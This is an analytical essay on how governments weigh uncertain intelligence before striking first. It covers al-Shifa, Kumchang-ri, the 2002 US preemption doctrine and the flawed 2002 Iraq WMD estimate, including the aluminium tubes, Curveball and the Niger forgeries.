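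It was harder to establish how close Iraq had come to a bomb. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make a single weapon from reactor fuel it already held under IAEA safeguards. It planned to use about 50 centrifuges to enrich 14 kilograms of uranium from 80 per cent to 93 per cent, then add the 12 kilograms from France. According to Reiter, some inspectors thought this could have produced a device by mid-1991. He considers that too early, because Iraq had not yet built the centrifuges, made the uranium gas to feed them or finished the bomb design. In 1992, bomb designers who had gone through the captured papers thought Iraq had been at least three years away.

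Dick Cheney, who had been US defence secretary during the war, concluded from the shorter estimates that intelligence agencies underestimate such programmes, and others in Washington drew the same conclusion. In a speech as vice-president in August 2002, he recalled that analysts had told him before the war that Saddam was at least five and perhaps ten years from a bomb. Afterwards, he said, "we learned that he had been much closer than that, perhaps within a year".

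The agencies had certainly missed a large programme. If a leader knows that his analysts tend to miss threats, he is right to treat a threat as more probable than they say. But one case isn't enough to establish such a tendency.

### Do nuclear estimates run high or low?

Miller (2022), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, checked 199 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries were seeking nuclear weapons or would seek them. Close to 80 per cent were correct. The table converts percentages from the paper's online appendix into counts.

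| Period | What analysts judged more likely | Assessments | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | Country seeks weapons | 32 | 14 | 18 |
| 1957–58 | Country does not | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| 1960–66 | Country seeks weapons | 51 | 43 | 8 |
| 1960–66 | Country does not | 105 | 92 | 13 |

Over the whole period there were 26 false positives and 17 false negatives. False positives outnumbered false negatives by 18 to 4 in 1957–58, but false negatives were more common in the 1960s, by 13 to 8. Miller attributes the improvement to analysts learning from their early failures, when they had repeatedly expected friendly countries such as West Germany, Japan and Sweden to seek a bomb. Analysts also became much better at judging when they could be certain. Of the judgments they presented as certain, 6 of 14 were right in 1957–58 and 29 of 31 in the 1960s.

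These were judgments about intentions, whereas Montgomery and Mount's *Misunderestimation* (2006) examined estimates of how weapons programmes were progressing in 16 of the 25 states thought to have attempted one. They found that the United States had overestimated progress much more often than it had underestimated it or been correct, mainly for reasons connected with policy.

Alex Bollfrass, a researcher at Harvard, found nearly the opposite. In an article for Good Authority, he wrote that American and British estimates had been correct well over 90 per cent of the time, and that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He called the exaggerated estimates of Iraq's weapons in 2003 a major exception.

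Part of the disagreement must come from what each researcher counts as an error. In 1969 British intelligence predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India exploded a nuclear device five years and four months later. As Bollfrass points out in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, the prediction was literally correct, although it gave ministers no reason to expect a test. American assessments of Argentina are also hard to score, because analysts rightly judged that Argentina was unlikely to build a bomb, but the assessments given to policymakers left out a secret enrichment plant that it was building. A former Argentine official said that his colleagues had camouflaged everything when an American attaché came to look at the plant.

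Because studies point in both directions, a government cannot reliably correct its agencies' estimates. Someone who remembered 1957–58 could have drawn the opposite lesson to Cheney's and told a president to discount every warning. Bollfrass did find that estimates tended to be more accurate where IAEA inspections were stricter. He argues that inspectors make secret work harder to hide, even if they only check the accounts at declared sites. Iraq in the 1980s is a difficult case for his argument, though the inspectors who came in 1991 had far greater powers.

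### Al-Shifa: a factory and a soil sample

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. On 20 August President Bill Clinton ordered cruise missile strikes on al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and on al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, the capital of Sudan.

The main evidence against the factory was a soil sample that a CIA agent had collected near it months before. A laboratory had found traces of EMPTA, a chemical that can be used to make the nerve agent VX. American officials said they knew of no commercial use for it. They also believed that Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, who had lived in Sudan until 1996, had invested in the country's military industry, and that the factory had links to that industry. The sample could show at most that the chemical had been in the ground at that spot, not that the factory had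 made it, and without a second sample nobody could rule out a mistake by the agent or the laboratory.

Officials knew little else about the factory. After the strike they said they had seen no sign that it sold any medicines, but it was one of Sudan's main producers and had a UN-approved contract to supply veterinary drugs to Iraq. They had not known that Salah Idris, a businessman based in Saudi Arabia, had bought it earlier that year. The United States froze his American bank accounts, then released the money in 1999 after he sued.

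The government could have collected more soil or watched the factory for longer. A pharmaceutical plant in a capital city was not going to move, and there was no known date after which it would have been harder to hit. The government chose 20 August because the CIA expected bin Laden to meet other leaders at one of the camps in Afghanistan that day. Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, later told the 9/11 Commission that he had thought about what might happen if they spared al-Shifa and someone released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. If Berger took the subway attack as the loss from holding back, M in the earlier formula would be very large, and one soil sample could be enough to justify a strike.

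The missiles destroyed the factory and killed a watchman. Germany's then ambassador to Sudan later guessed that the loss of medicines had led to tens of thousands of deaths, but nobody has counted them. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, and the United States opposed the request. Clinton and his advisers continued to defend the decision, but the 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. If al-Shifa was a false positive, as seems likely, the United States bore little of the harm from its mistake.

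### Kumchang-ri: asking to look

Three days before the missiles hit Khartoum, the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence had found a large underground complex in North Korea. Satellites had detected thousands of people digging into a mountain at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres from the Yongbyon nuclear centre. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea had frozen its plutonium production at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Some American analysts thought the tunnels were meant for a new reactor or a reprocessing plant, either of which would have broken the agreement.

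The suspicion about North Korea was better founded than the one about al-Shifa. The North had already produced plutonium, and the excavation clearly existed. But its purpose was unknown, and officials did not think that any reactor inside was close to completion, so they had time to ask what it was for. A strike would also have been far more dangerous. Reiter quotes General Gary Luck, who had commanded American forces in South Korea, as saying that after an Osirak-style raid on the North, "they will be coming south."

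North Korea first demanded $300 million for a visit. In March 1999 it agreed to let Americans in, while the United States promised help with growing potatoes and gave food aid. A team inspected the site that May and found unfinished, empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the complex contained neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant, finished or under construction, and that its layout was poorly suited to either. North Korea had had nine months to clear out the tunnels, but removing equipment would not have changed their shape. A second visit in May 2000 found nothing new.

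The same administration had bombed the Sudanese site, where the evidence was weaker, and negotiated over the North Korean one. The likely consequences of an attack can explain the difference. Sudan had no means of hitting back, but North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul, so a mistake there would have been disastrous for Washington's own side. In the earlier formula, a prospect of war raises both F and C, and so raises the probability that a government should require before it strikes.

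The United States waited nine months for access to Kumchang-ri, provided some food aid and a potato project, and avoided a possible war over an empty underground site. But the visits could clear only that site. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and in 2010 the North Koreans showed visiting American scientists a hall of centrifuges at Yongbyon.

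## The 2002 US National Security Strategy and action under uncertainty

George W. Bush's administration published a general doctrine on when to strike first, which Bill Clinton's administration had lacked when it bombed al-Shifa and bargained over Kumchang-ri. The doctrine appeared in *The National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2002), a report that Congress requires from the White House, on 20 September 2002, six months before the invasion of Iraq. In the covering letter Bush wrote that America would act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed". Earlier presidents had all reserved the right to forestall an imminent attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bush and Preventive War*, but Bush also claimed a right to disarm an enemy whose weapons might endanger the country later. Some members of Congress and some allies criticised the strategy,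 as Kucia (2002) reported in *Arms Control Today*.

### The one per cent rule and the West Point speech

The reasoning goes back to the weeks after al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001. That November the CIA's director, George Tenet, briefed Vice-President Dick Cheney and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, about a meeting in Kandahar where Osama bin Laden had talked with Pakistani nuclear scientists shortly before the attacks. The journalist Ron Suskind read his account of the briefing aloud on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. In it, Cheney replies that the government must treat even a 1 per cent chance that the scientists are helping al-Qaeda to build a bomb "as a certainty, in terms of our response". He adds: "It's not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence." The quotations come from Suskind's reporting, not from any public statement, and he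 published them only in 2006.

Suskind told The American Prospect, in *Doctrinal Errors*, that the rule made "mere suspicion" the standard for action. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) pointed out that the administration plainly did not respond to every 1 per cent threat as if it were certain. Because nearly anything has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the magazine saw the rule mainly as an excuse for officials to ignore analysis they disliked.

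The rule is sensible for some responses. In the threshold formula, the required probability falls to 1 per cent when the loss from a miss (M) is 99 times the loss from a wrongful strike (F). Questioning a few scientists by mistake does so little harm that failing to stop a terrorist bomb would easily be more than 99 times worse. But if a mistaken invasion would kill 50,000 people, and only deaths count, a miss would have to kill about five million to justify invading at 1 per cent. Cheney's wording, as Suskind gives it, leaves out F. It also doesn't cover cases where acting carries 1 per cent dangers of its own, such as the chance that an invaded dictator hands his weapons to terrorists.

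Bush made the public case on 1 June in his *Graduation Speech at West Point* (2002). He said the September 11 attackers had needed only a few hundred thousand dollars, less than the price of one tank, whereas earlier enemies had needed great armies and industries. He argued that deterrence "means nothing" against terrorist networks with no country to defend, and that containment could not work when "unbalanced dictators" might secretly give weapons of mass destruction to such networks. He allowed that both policies still applied in some cases but warned, in the line people remember, that "if we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long."

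### The argument of the 2002 text

The strategy sets out the doctrine in its fifth chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, which begins with deterrence. The White House argued that in the Cold War the United States had faced a "risk-averse adversary" who treated weapons of mass destruction as a last resort. Rogue states, however, regarded them as "weapons of choice", useful for intimidating neighbours and for blackmailing the United States into staying out of regional wars. The wording is more careful than in Bush's West Point speech, with deterrence described as "less likely to work" against the leaders of rogue states and the claim that it "will not work" reserved for terrorists.

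Lawyers had often accepted a first strike as self-defence only against an imminent threat, usually a "visible mobilization" of forces preparing to attack. The White House replied that "we must adapt the concept of imminent threat", because the new enemies would rely on weapons that they could hide, deliver covertly and use without warning. It said they would not attack by conventional means because "they know such attacks would fail". This is in tension with the claim about deterrence. A government that avoids attacks it expects to fail is weighing consequences, so a threat of retaliation could influence it too, at least where it could not hope to hide its role in an attack.

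The White House concluded that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction", and that a greater threat also made the case for anticipatory action more compelling, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

The National Security Strategy set some limits on pre-emption. The United States would not use force against every emerging threat, and it would build better intelligence, seek a common assessment with its allies and keep its force "measured". (The promise not to hesitate to act alone comes in an earlier chapter and refers to terrorists.) The White House also warned other nations not to use pre-emption "as a pretext for aggression". That warning covers a government acting in bad faith, but not one that sincerely believes in weapons that do not exist. In his covering letter, Bush warned that "History will judge harshly those who saw this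 coming danger but failed to act", but he gave no matching warning for leaders who saw a danger that was not there.

### How near, and how sure

People arguing about the doctrine tend to confuse relaxing how near a threat must be before a government strikes with relaxing how sure the government must be that the threat exists. A government that has seen a rival's bomb but doesn't know when the rival will use it needs to relax only the standard for nearness, while one that merely suspects there is a bomb needs to relax the standard for certainty.

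The 2002 National Security Strategy makes the first change openly. It accepts uncertainty about the "time and place of the enemy's attack", a phrase that assumes an enemy intends to attack. The White House never wrote that doubtful evidence of a weapon was good enough. It promised "timely, accurate information", and Bush's letter referred to using "the best intelligence".

The two changes are harder to separate in practice, though. An army massing on a border is strong evidence both that a threat exists and that it is near. A government that acts before the army gathers must rely instead on informants, intercepted messages and records of the suspect's purchases. The sentence about greater threats adds to the problem, because "greater" could mean more probable or more destructive. If it means more destructive, the sentence implies that a president should accept weaker evidence as the imagined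 harm grows.

Officials went further than the strategy before it was published. On 8 September 2002 five of them argued for action on Iraq on the Sunday television programmes, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Threat by Iraq Grows, U.S. Says*. Rice told CNN's *Late Edition* (2002) that "there will always be some uncertainty about how quickly he can acquire nuclear weapons", and that nobody wanted the smoking gun "to be a mushroom cloud". She was talking about timing, having just said that the United States did know Saddam Hussein was pursuing a nuclear weapon, though people often quote the mushroom cloud remark as an argument for acting without proof.

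The rest of the interview, however, was about proof. Rice said that nobody would want to wait for "100 percent surety" that Saddam had a weapon able to reach the United States, since certainty might come only when "something lands on our territory". She also said twice that the burden of proof was on him. He had agreed to disarm after the 1991 war, she argued, so he had to convince the world that he was complying, and the United States did not have to show that he was seeking such weapons. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, made a similar point the same day in an interview that the website Leading to War (2002) reproduces. He said that asking for a smoking gun meant treating the matter as law enforcement, and that the only way to be absolutely certain that a dictator had a nuclear weapon was to see him use it.

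Both were right that certainty could come too late, but a government that is 60 per cent sure can try to become 90 per cent sure before it acts. Rice complained that no inspectors had been in Iraq for four years. Their absence was a reason to worry, but also a reason to expect that new inspections would reveal a great deal. She also named no deadline like the start-up date at Osirak, after which an attack would have become too dangerous.

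She also appealed to history, saying that "you are always surprised" by how quickly someone gets a terrible weapon. She cited the Soviet bomb, which came in 1949 when Americans had expected it in 1955, and Iraq's progress before 1991. Those underestimates were real, but American analysts had also erred in the other direction in the late 1950s, when they expected West Germany and Japan to pursue a bomb that neither ever built.

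### A lower bar for the same evidence

Rumsfeld testified in July 2003 that the coalition had invaded Iraq because it "saw the existing evidence in a new light" through the experience of 11 September, not because it had dramatic new evidence about Iraq's weapons, PBS NewsHour reported in *Rumsfeld Defends Pre- and Post-Iraq War Actions* (2003).

The threshold formula shows how that can happen. If ministers in the earlier example, where F is 40, raised M from 60 to 360 after a terrorist attack, the threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. Intelligence that supported a probability of 0.3 would then justify a war, though it would not have done so before the attack.

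Raising M after such an attack isn't necessarily a mistake. The hijackers had shown that al-Qaeda would kill as many Americans as it could, so a nuclear weapon in its hands would be worse than officials had assumed. But this was evidence about al-Qaeda, not Iraq. Rice conceded in the CNN interview that the United States did not know of any role for Saddam in the attacks, and said that requiring one set the bar "far too high". To apply the larger M to Iraq, officials had to assume that Saddam would use a nuclear weapon, or give it away, despite the retaliation he could expect.

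The threshold then depends on how well deterrence works. Suppose an attack with the suspected weapon would cause a loss of 3,600. If a real programme has a one-in-ten chance of leading to such an attack, M is 360 and the threshold is 0.1. If deterrence cuts that chance to one in a hundred, M is 36 and the threshold rises to 40/76, or about 0.53. Given the same evidence about the programme, a government that believes deterrence will fail can go to war on a suspicion, while one that trusts deterrence must first think the programme probably exists.

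Jeffrey Record criticised this part of the strategy in *Nuclear Deterrence, Preventive War, and Counterproliferation*, a July 2004 Cato Institute study. He argued that rogue states have territory, leaders and armed forces to lose, and that none had ever used weapons of mass destruction against an enemy able to retaliate devastatingly. He thought the threat of nuclear retaliation partly explained why Iraq fired no chemical weapons at Israel, Saudi Arabia or coalition troops in the 1990–91 crisis. He agreed with the White House about al-Qaeda, which had little to lose and was already at war with the United States. Record admitted that nobody can prove why an attack did not happen. Still, Iraq's conduct in 1991 is direct evidence of how Saddam behaved under threat, unlike the attacks of 11 September.

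### Hidden weapons and borrowed rights

The best argument for the doctrine is that some attacks give no visible warning. No army massed before 11 September. If a small group can carry a biological weapon into a city, a government that waits for mobilisation will not act until people are dying, and a legal rule that requires it to wait protects only the attacker. The Heritage Foundation's *The New National Security Strategy* defended pre-emption as part of every state's inherent right to self-defence, and added that a credible American threat to strike might deter governments from seeking such weapons or helping terrorists. However, it blurred the two standards by invoking a right to act against "imminent threats" and supporting it with Bush's phrase about threats that are not yet fully formed. It also assumed that the president would be acting on "sound information", which is hardest to get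 when the weapons are hidden.

A search that finds nothing is some evidence that there is no programme, even though a concealed programme can look the same as none. Suppose the probability of a programme is 0.5, and a search would find a real one six times in ten and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The estimate should stay unchanged only if the suspect can hide everything, and an official who assumes perfect concealment has made the suspicion impossible to refute.

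Critics also worried that other states might use the doctrine. Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* described the administration as arguing that the classic doctrine "must be enlarged", and any state could claim the enlarged right. The White House tried to confine it to rogue states, which it defined as brutal at home, contemptuous of international law, determined to get weapons of mass destruction, supportive of terrorism and hostile to the United States, but the state making the accusation decides who fits that definition. India and Pakistan each have nuclear weapons that they can conceal, and each could cite the argument against the other. In early 2003 an American army was assembling in Kuwait in plain view, so by the older test of visible mobilisation Iraq had a stronger claim to strike first than the United States did. Record concluded that preventive war "can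 be indistinguishable from outright aggression", though he would not rule it out in every circumstance.

Even a state that is right about the threat may do better not to strike first. RAND cites Israel's decision not to attack Egypt first in October 1973, when the political harm of appearing to start the war outweighed the considerable military advantage of striking first.

### What the 2006 strategy kept

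By March 2006, when the administration published its next strategy, the search in Iraq had found no stockpiles. J.D. Crouch (2006), in *Press Briefing on the National Security Strategy*, called the new document "the same broad strategy". CBS News' *Bush Reaffirms Strike-First Policy* quotes its key sentence: "The place of pre-emption in our national security strategy remains the same". The new strategy also kept the passage accepting uncertainty about time and place, which Stephen Hadley, by then national security adviser, read from in a speech published by the White House (2006). The wording on force softened slightly, from saying that the United States "will, if necessary, act preemptively" in 2002 to saying that it did "not rule out the use of force before attacks occur" in 2006.

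Hadley conceded that "we need better intelligence". The 2006 strategy acknowledged that the pre-war estimates of Iraq's stockpiles had been wrong, but it treated some uncertainty about hidden programmes as unavoidable and blamed Saddam for bluffing. It went further than the 2002 text by accepting uncertainty about the programmes themselves and by holding that dictators who left others guessing did so at their own risk. Bush told that year's West Point graduates that America would still "confront threats before they fully materialize", as The Washington Times (2006) reported. Susan Rice (2006), in *Statement on the 2006 National Security Strategy*, called the doctrine discredited and said that its presumed target had moved from Iraq to Iran. She thought the preoccupation with Iraq had given Iran four years to pursue its nuclear ambitions.

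Later presidents were readier to drop pre-emption as a doctrine than to give it up as an option. In his 2010 strategy, Barack Obama promised to exhaust other means before war where possible. Neither Donald Trump in 2017 nor Joe Biden in 2022 restored pre-emption as a general principle, although Biden kept other means in reserve in case diplomacy failed to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. In his 2025 strategy, Trump stated a preference for non-intervention, set a high bar for exceptions, and listed the June 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites among his successes.

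## How US intelligence judged Iraq's weapons in 2002

In September 2002, Rice and Rumsfeld argued on television that waiting for certainty was too dangerous. At that point, the American intelligence agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a later Senate report. These estimates are the agencies' joint judgments and the most authoritative documents they issue. Four Democratic senators asked for one on Iraq's programmes between 9 and 17 September, when Congress was about to debate going to war.

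The officials in charge would ideally have had about three months, but they finished in under three weeks. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), they took much of the wording from earlier papers, met the agencies' analysts for only one day, and skipped the usual review by outside experts. One of the managers later said the outside experts would only have been "an amen chorus".

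### What the agencies concluded

*Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), which the US intelligence agencies approved on 1 October, stated without qualification that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". It also judged that Iraq, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The table lists the main judgments and the agencies' confidence in each.

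| Judgment | Confidence | Dissent in the key judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical weapons, probably 100 to 500 tonnes of agent | High that it has them; "little specific information" on the amount | None |
| Iraq has biological weapons | High | None |
| Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme | Moderate | State Department |
| Iraq is likely to have a nuclear weapon by 2007–2009 | Moderate | State Department |
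| Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within months to a year of getting enough fissile material | High | None |
| Iraq is developing a drone, probably to spread biological agents | Not rated | Air Force |
| Saddam might share weapons with al-Qaeda in desperation | Low | None |

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research accepted that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons, but it saw no compelling case that he was making a coherent effort to get them. It declined to offer a timeline "for the completion of activities it does not now see happening".

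The low-confidence judgment about al-Qaeda undercut the administration's main reason for treating Iraq as more dangerous after 11 September. The agencies thought Saddam was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States because an attack would give Washington a better reason for war. They thought he might help al-Qaeda carry out a chemical or biological attack if he was desperate and wanted a last chance at revenge, a situation most likely to arise from an invasion.

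### The short date and the long date

The agencies' estimate of when Iraq could build a bomb depended on where it got the fissile material. They judged that Iraq probably could not make a weapon until 2007 to 2009 if it had to enrich its own uranium, but could make one within several months to a year if it obtained enough material abroad. They also described a faster domestic route, which would produce enough material by 2005 to 2007, but called it much less likely.

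The long date was less solid than it looked. Since the mid-1990s the agencies had thought Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb. The *Case Study* (2005) of the presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman recounts that in 1997 the agencies admitted they did not know whether that period had begun. Adding five to seven years to 2002 gives 2007 to 2009, but in the same estimate most agencies dated the restart of the programme to about December 1998.

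The shorter estimate reached the public most forcefully. On 7 October Bush said that if Iraq could "produce, buy, or steal" an amount of highly enriched uranium slightly larger than a softball, it could have a nuclear weapon in less than a year. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* reproduces the passage. Bush's claim was accurate as a conditional statement, but the word "produce" applied the one-year figure to Iraq enriching its own uranium, a route the agencies expected to take until 2007 or later.

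The short date also carried the higher confidence rating, which was easy to misread. The agencies were confident that Iraq could build a bomb quickly once it had the material, but the key judgments give no probability that it would get the material. If Iraq had a one-in-fifty chance of buying enough uranium for a bomb in a given year, its chance of building a bomb that way was at most one in fifty, however good its engineers were.

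A purchase of fissile material was frightening because it could happen without warning. An enrichment plant takes years to build and might show up on satellite photographs, but a few kilograms of smuggled metal would not. The longer estimate also depended on analysts noticing Iraq's progress, which they had failed to do before 1991. A president who feared a nuclear attack most would naturally plan around the shorter estimate, and nobody had told him how likely a purchase was.

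### The aluminium tubes

Most agencies based their nuclear judgment mainly on Iraq's attempts to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy, 7075-T6. They learned of these attempts in March 2001 and obtained samples after a shipment was intercepted overseas. The CIA thought the tubes were rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders inside centrifuges. The Energy Department, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought they were casings for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq already made.

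Everyone agreed that Iraq could, with enough effort, use the tubes in centrifuges. Most of the evidence about what Iraq intended to use them for comes from the Robb-Silberman commission.

| Feature | As centrifuge rotors | As rocket casings |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Suitable | Iraq and at least 14 other countries had used it in rockets |
| Diameter | Workable but inefficient | Matched the Nasser 81 |
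| Wall thickness | Too thick, according to the Energy Department; the CIA cited older thick-walled designs | Matched tubes that Iraq had used in 1996 |
| Precision | Less exact than centrifuges normally require | More exact than expected, though inexperienced engineers often over-specify when copying a design |
| Quantity | Enough for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, far more than any country seeking a first bomb had run | Large orders suggested rockets to the State Department |

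The estimate also treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of how badly Iraq wanted the tubes. But an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 a tube for a less precise version.

Specialists at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center had reassured the CIA by saying that the tubes would make poor rocket casings. But the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket, although the Energy Department had circulated them in August 2001. The rocket was a copy of the Italian Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications. The agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. It also tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department. A CIA analyst told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, "We were trying to prove some things that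 we wanted to prove".

The tubes' close match with the rocket should have been treated as strong evidence that they were meant for rockets. Suppose an analyst first thought centrifuges three times as likely as rockets. Tubes for the rocket would always match it, while tubes for centrifuges might match it by coincidence one time in twenty. The match would then change the odds from 3 to 1 in favour of centrifuges to 20 to 3 against, leaving a probability of about 13 per cent that the tubes were for centrifuges.

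The CIA rejected this conclusion, calling the rockets a "cover story". If Iraq had chosen the tubes' dimensions to disguise their use in centrifuges, the match with the rocket would not show that they were for rockets. But the State Department had noticed that the Iraqis took unusually little care to hide the purchases. After the war Jafar, the former head of the enrichment programme, pointed out that rockets would have been a poor disguise, since Iraq had trouble importing anything. American investigators concluded that the tubes were for rockets, although they could not fully explain why Iraq had wanted them made so precisely.

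The Energy Department still agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on other purchases, the movements of Iraqi scientists and reports that Iraq was seeking African uranium. The other agencies gave the uranium reports little weight, so the majority agreed on the conclusion but not on which evidence supported it. The department's analyst later conceded to the Robb-Silberman commission that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting".

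### Curveball

The agencies' belief that Iraq was making biological weapons in lorries and railway wagons came almost entirely from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball. He was seeking asylum in Germany, and German intelligence would not let the Americans question him. It passed reports of what he said to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 of them between January 2000 and September 2001. The Defense Intelligence Agency never tried to check whether he was reliable. Its officers saw their job as passing the reports on, and left the checking to the analysts who read them.

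The analysts became more certain as the reports accumulated, although most of the new information came from the same man. In December 2000 they wrote that they could not confirm whether Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. In September 2002 Tenet, the CIA's director, told senators that "we know" Iraq had mobile production units.

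Three other sources each provided one report that seemed to support Curveball. One of them later took back his story. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The Defense Intelligence Agency warned in May 2002 that this source was a fabricator, but the agency did not withdraw his report, and analysts began using it again two months later. In the estimate, the agencies attributed their claims about mobile laboratories to multiple sources without saying how much they depended on Curveball.

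There were many reasons to doubt him. An American officer who met him in May 2000 found him badly hungover and speaking excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In 2001 satellite pictures showed a wall across the route he said the mobile laboratories took through one site. Analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service, which was inclined to believe much of his story, warned that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

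That autumn, a German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that questioning Curveball would be "a waste of time" and that he might be making things up. The division chief did not think this very important because he assumed the agencies had other good sources. When CIA officers argued about Curveball on 19 December, an analyst defended him, saying his reports were detailed, technically sound and partly confirmed. An operations officer replied that the confirmed parts showed only that Curveball had been to certain places, not that anyone there was making biological weapons.

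The operations officer's reasoning was sound, but the analyst's view prevailed. The agencies' estimate had called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning that the machines he described could work, though most readers would have taken it to mean that he was trustworthy. The doubts never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used Curveball's story at the United Nations in February 2003. Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, denied that the division chief had warned them.

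The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and travel records showed that he had been outside Iraq at the time of a fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed at a production site. The CIA thought he had probably lied to obtain permanent asylum.

### The Niger papers

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tonnes of yellowcake, a concentrated form of natural uranium. After Vice-President Cheney asked for more information, the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister told him that he knew of no such contract, but that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999, which he had taken to mean uranium sales. Analysts who believed the reports of a deal and analysts who doubted them could therefore both find support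 in Wilson's trip.

In the body of the estimate, the agencies mentioned a reported Iraqi deal to buy African uranium but could not confirm it, and the State Department called such claims "highly dubious". On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome copies of the supposed contract. State Department analysts soon suspected the contract was forged, but the CIA's weapons analysts did not get copies for months and kept answering officials' questions without mentioning the doubts. Bush cited a British version of the claim in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003.

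The IAEA recognised the papers as forgeries as soon as it examined them. They had false signatures and misspellings, and one referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA withdrew its reports in April 2003, after the invasion had begun.

Even a genuine contract would not have put Iraq months from a bomb. Iraq would still have had to enrich the yellowcake, and the agencies expected that step to take until 2007 or later. Iraq already had about 500 tonnes of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium under yearly international inspection. A secret purchase would have been good evidence that it wanted a covert programme, since the purchase would have given it uranium that inspectors were not counting, but little evidence of how soon the programme might succeed.

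### How suspicion hardened

The Robb-Silberman commission accepted that analysts had reason to suspect Iraq, since Saddam had used chemical weapons, hidden his programmes from inspectors and failed to account for old stocks. But it criticised them for turning a reasonable hypothesis into a presumption, writing that "analysts shifted the burden of proof, requiring evidence that Iraq did *not* have WMD". Few Iraqis could have supplied such evidence. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, intelligence officers valued sources who confirmed the programmes and tended to assume that those who denied them were lying or ignorant. They also directed their human sources to find the weapons without asking them whether any existed.

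Analysts assumed that Iraq was good at hiding things, and this assumption removed most of their remaining doubts. In a memorandum for a senior official, the CIA wrote of the mobile laboratories that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". (UNSCOM was the United Nations inspection body in Iraq until 1998.) The CIA was treating failed searches as evidence of good hiding, and analysts applied the same reasoning to newer results. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no biological weapons work at a vaccine institute in Amiriyah, which the agencies had listed as a suspected production site. Many analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception.

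The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence used the word "layering" for building new judgments on old ones without carrying the doubts forward. The estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons was a clear example. Analysts regarded a particular kind of tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. They inferred from the trucks' presence that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in spring 2002, and largely from that inference that it had restarted production and added to its stockpile. If each of these three steps had a 70 per cent chance of being right, given that the previous ones were right, the chance that all three were right would be about 34 per cent.

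The warnings in the text did little to correct this. The Carnegie Endowment counted forty caveats or conditions in the declassified parts of the estimate, including fifteen uses of "probably". The agencies also wrote that they lacked specific information on many aspects of Iraq's programmes, but they did not say that there might be nothing to find. They added that Iraq was concealing part of its effort, which encouraged readers to think that the truth was worse than the estimate.

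The agencies had procedures for setting up a team to argue the opposite case, but nobody set one up. The president's daily intelligence briefings made the problem worse. The Robb-Silberman commission found that the briefings had attention-grabbing headlines, and that frequent articles on one subject could look like growing confirmation even when all the articles relied on a single source.

### "We do not know" or "no"

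Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, thought the agencies had reasonably inferred that Iraq was hiding weapons but were too confident in that conclusion. Saddam had endured years of sanctions that he could apparently have ended by proving he had disarmed. The most natural explanation was that he still had something to hide. Jervis thought analysts believed the individual reports largely because they fitted this picture, then counted the same reports as independent support for it. He argued that better analysis would have made the estimate less certain but would not have reversed it.

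The Robb-Silberman commission came close to this view when it said the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they did not know. Only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to halt work and destroy weapons. The commission thought doubts would have remained even if the CIA had recruited one of these advisers.

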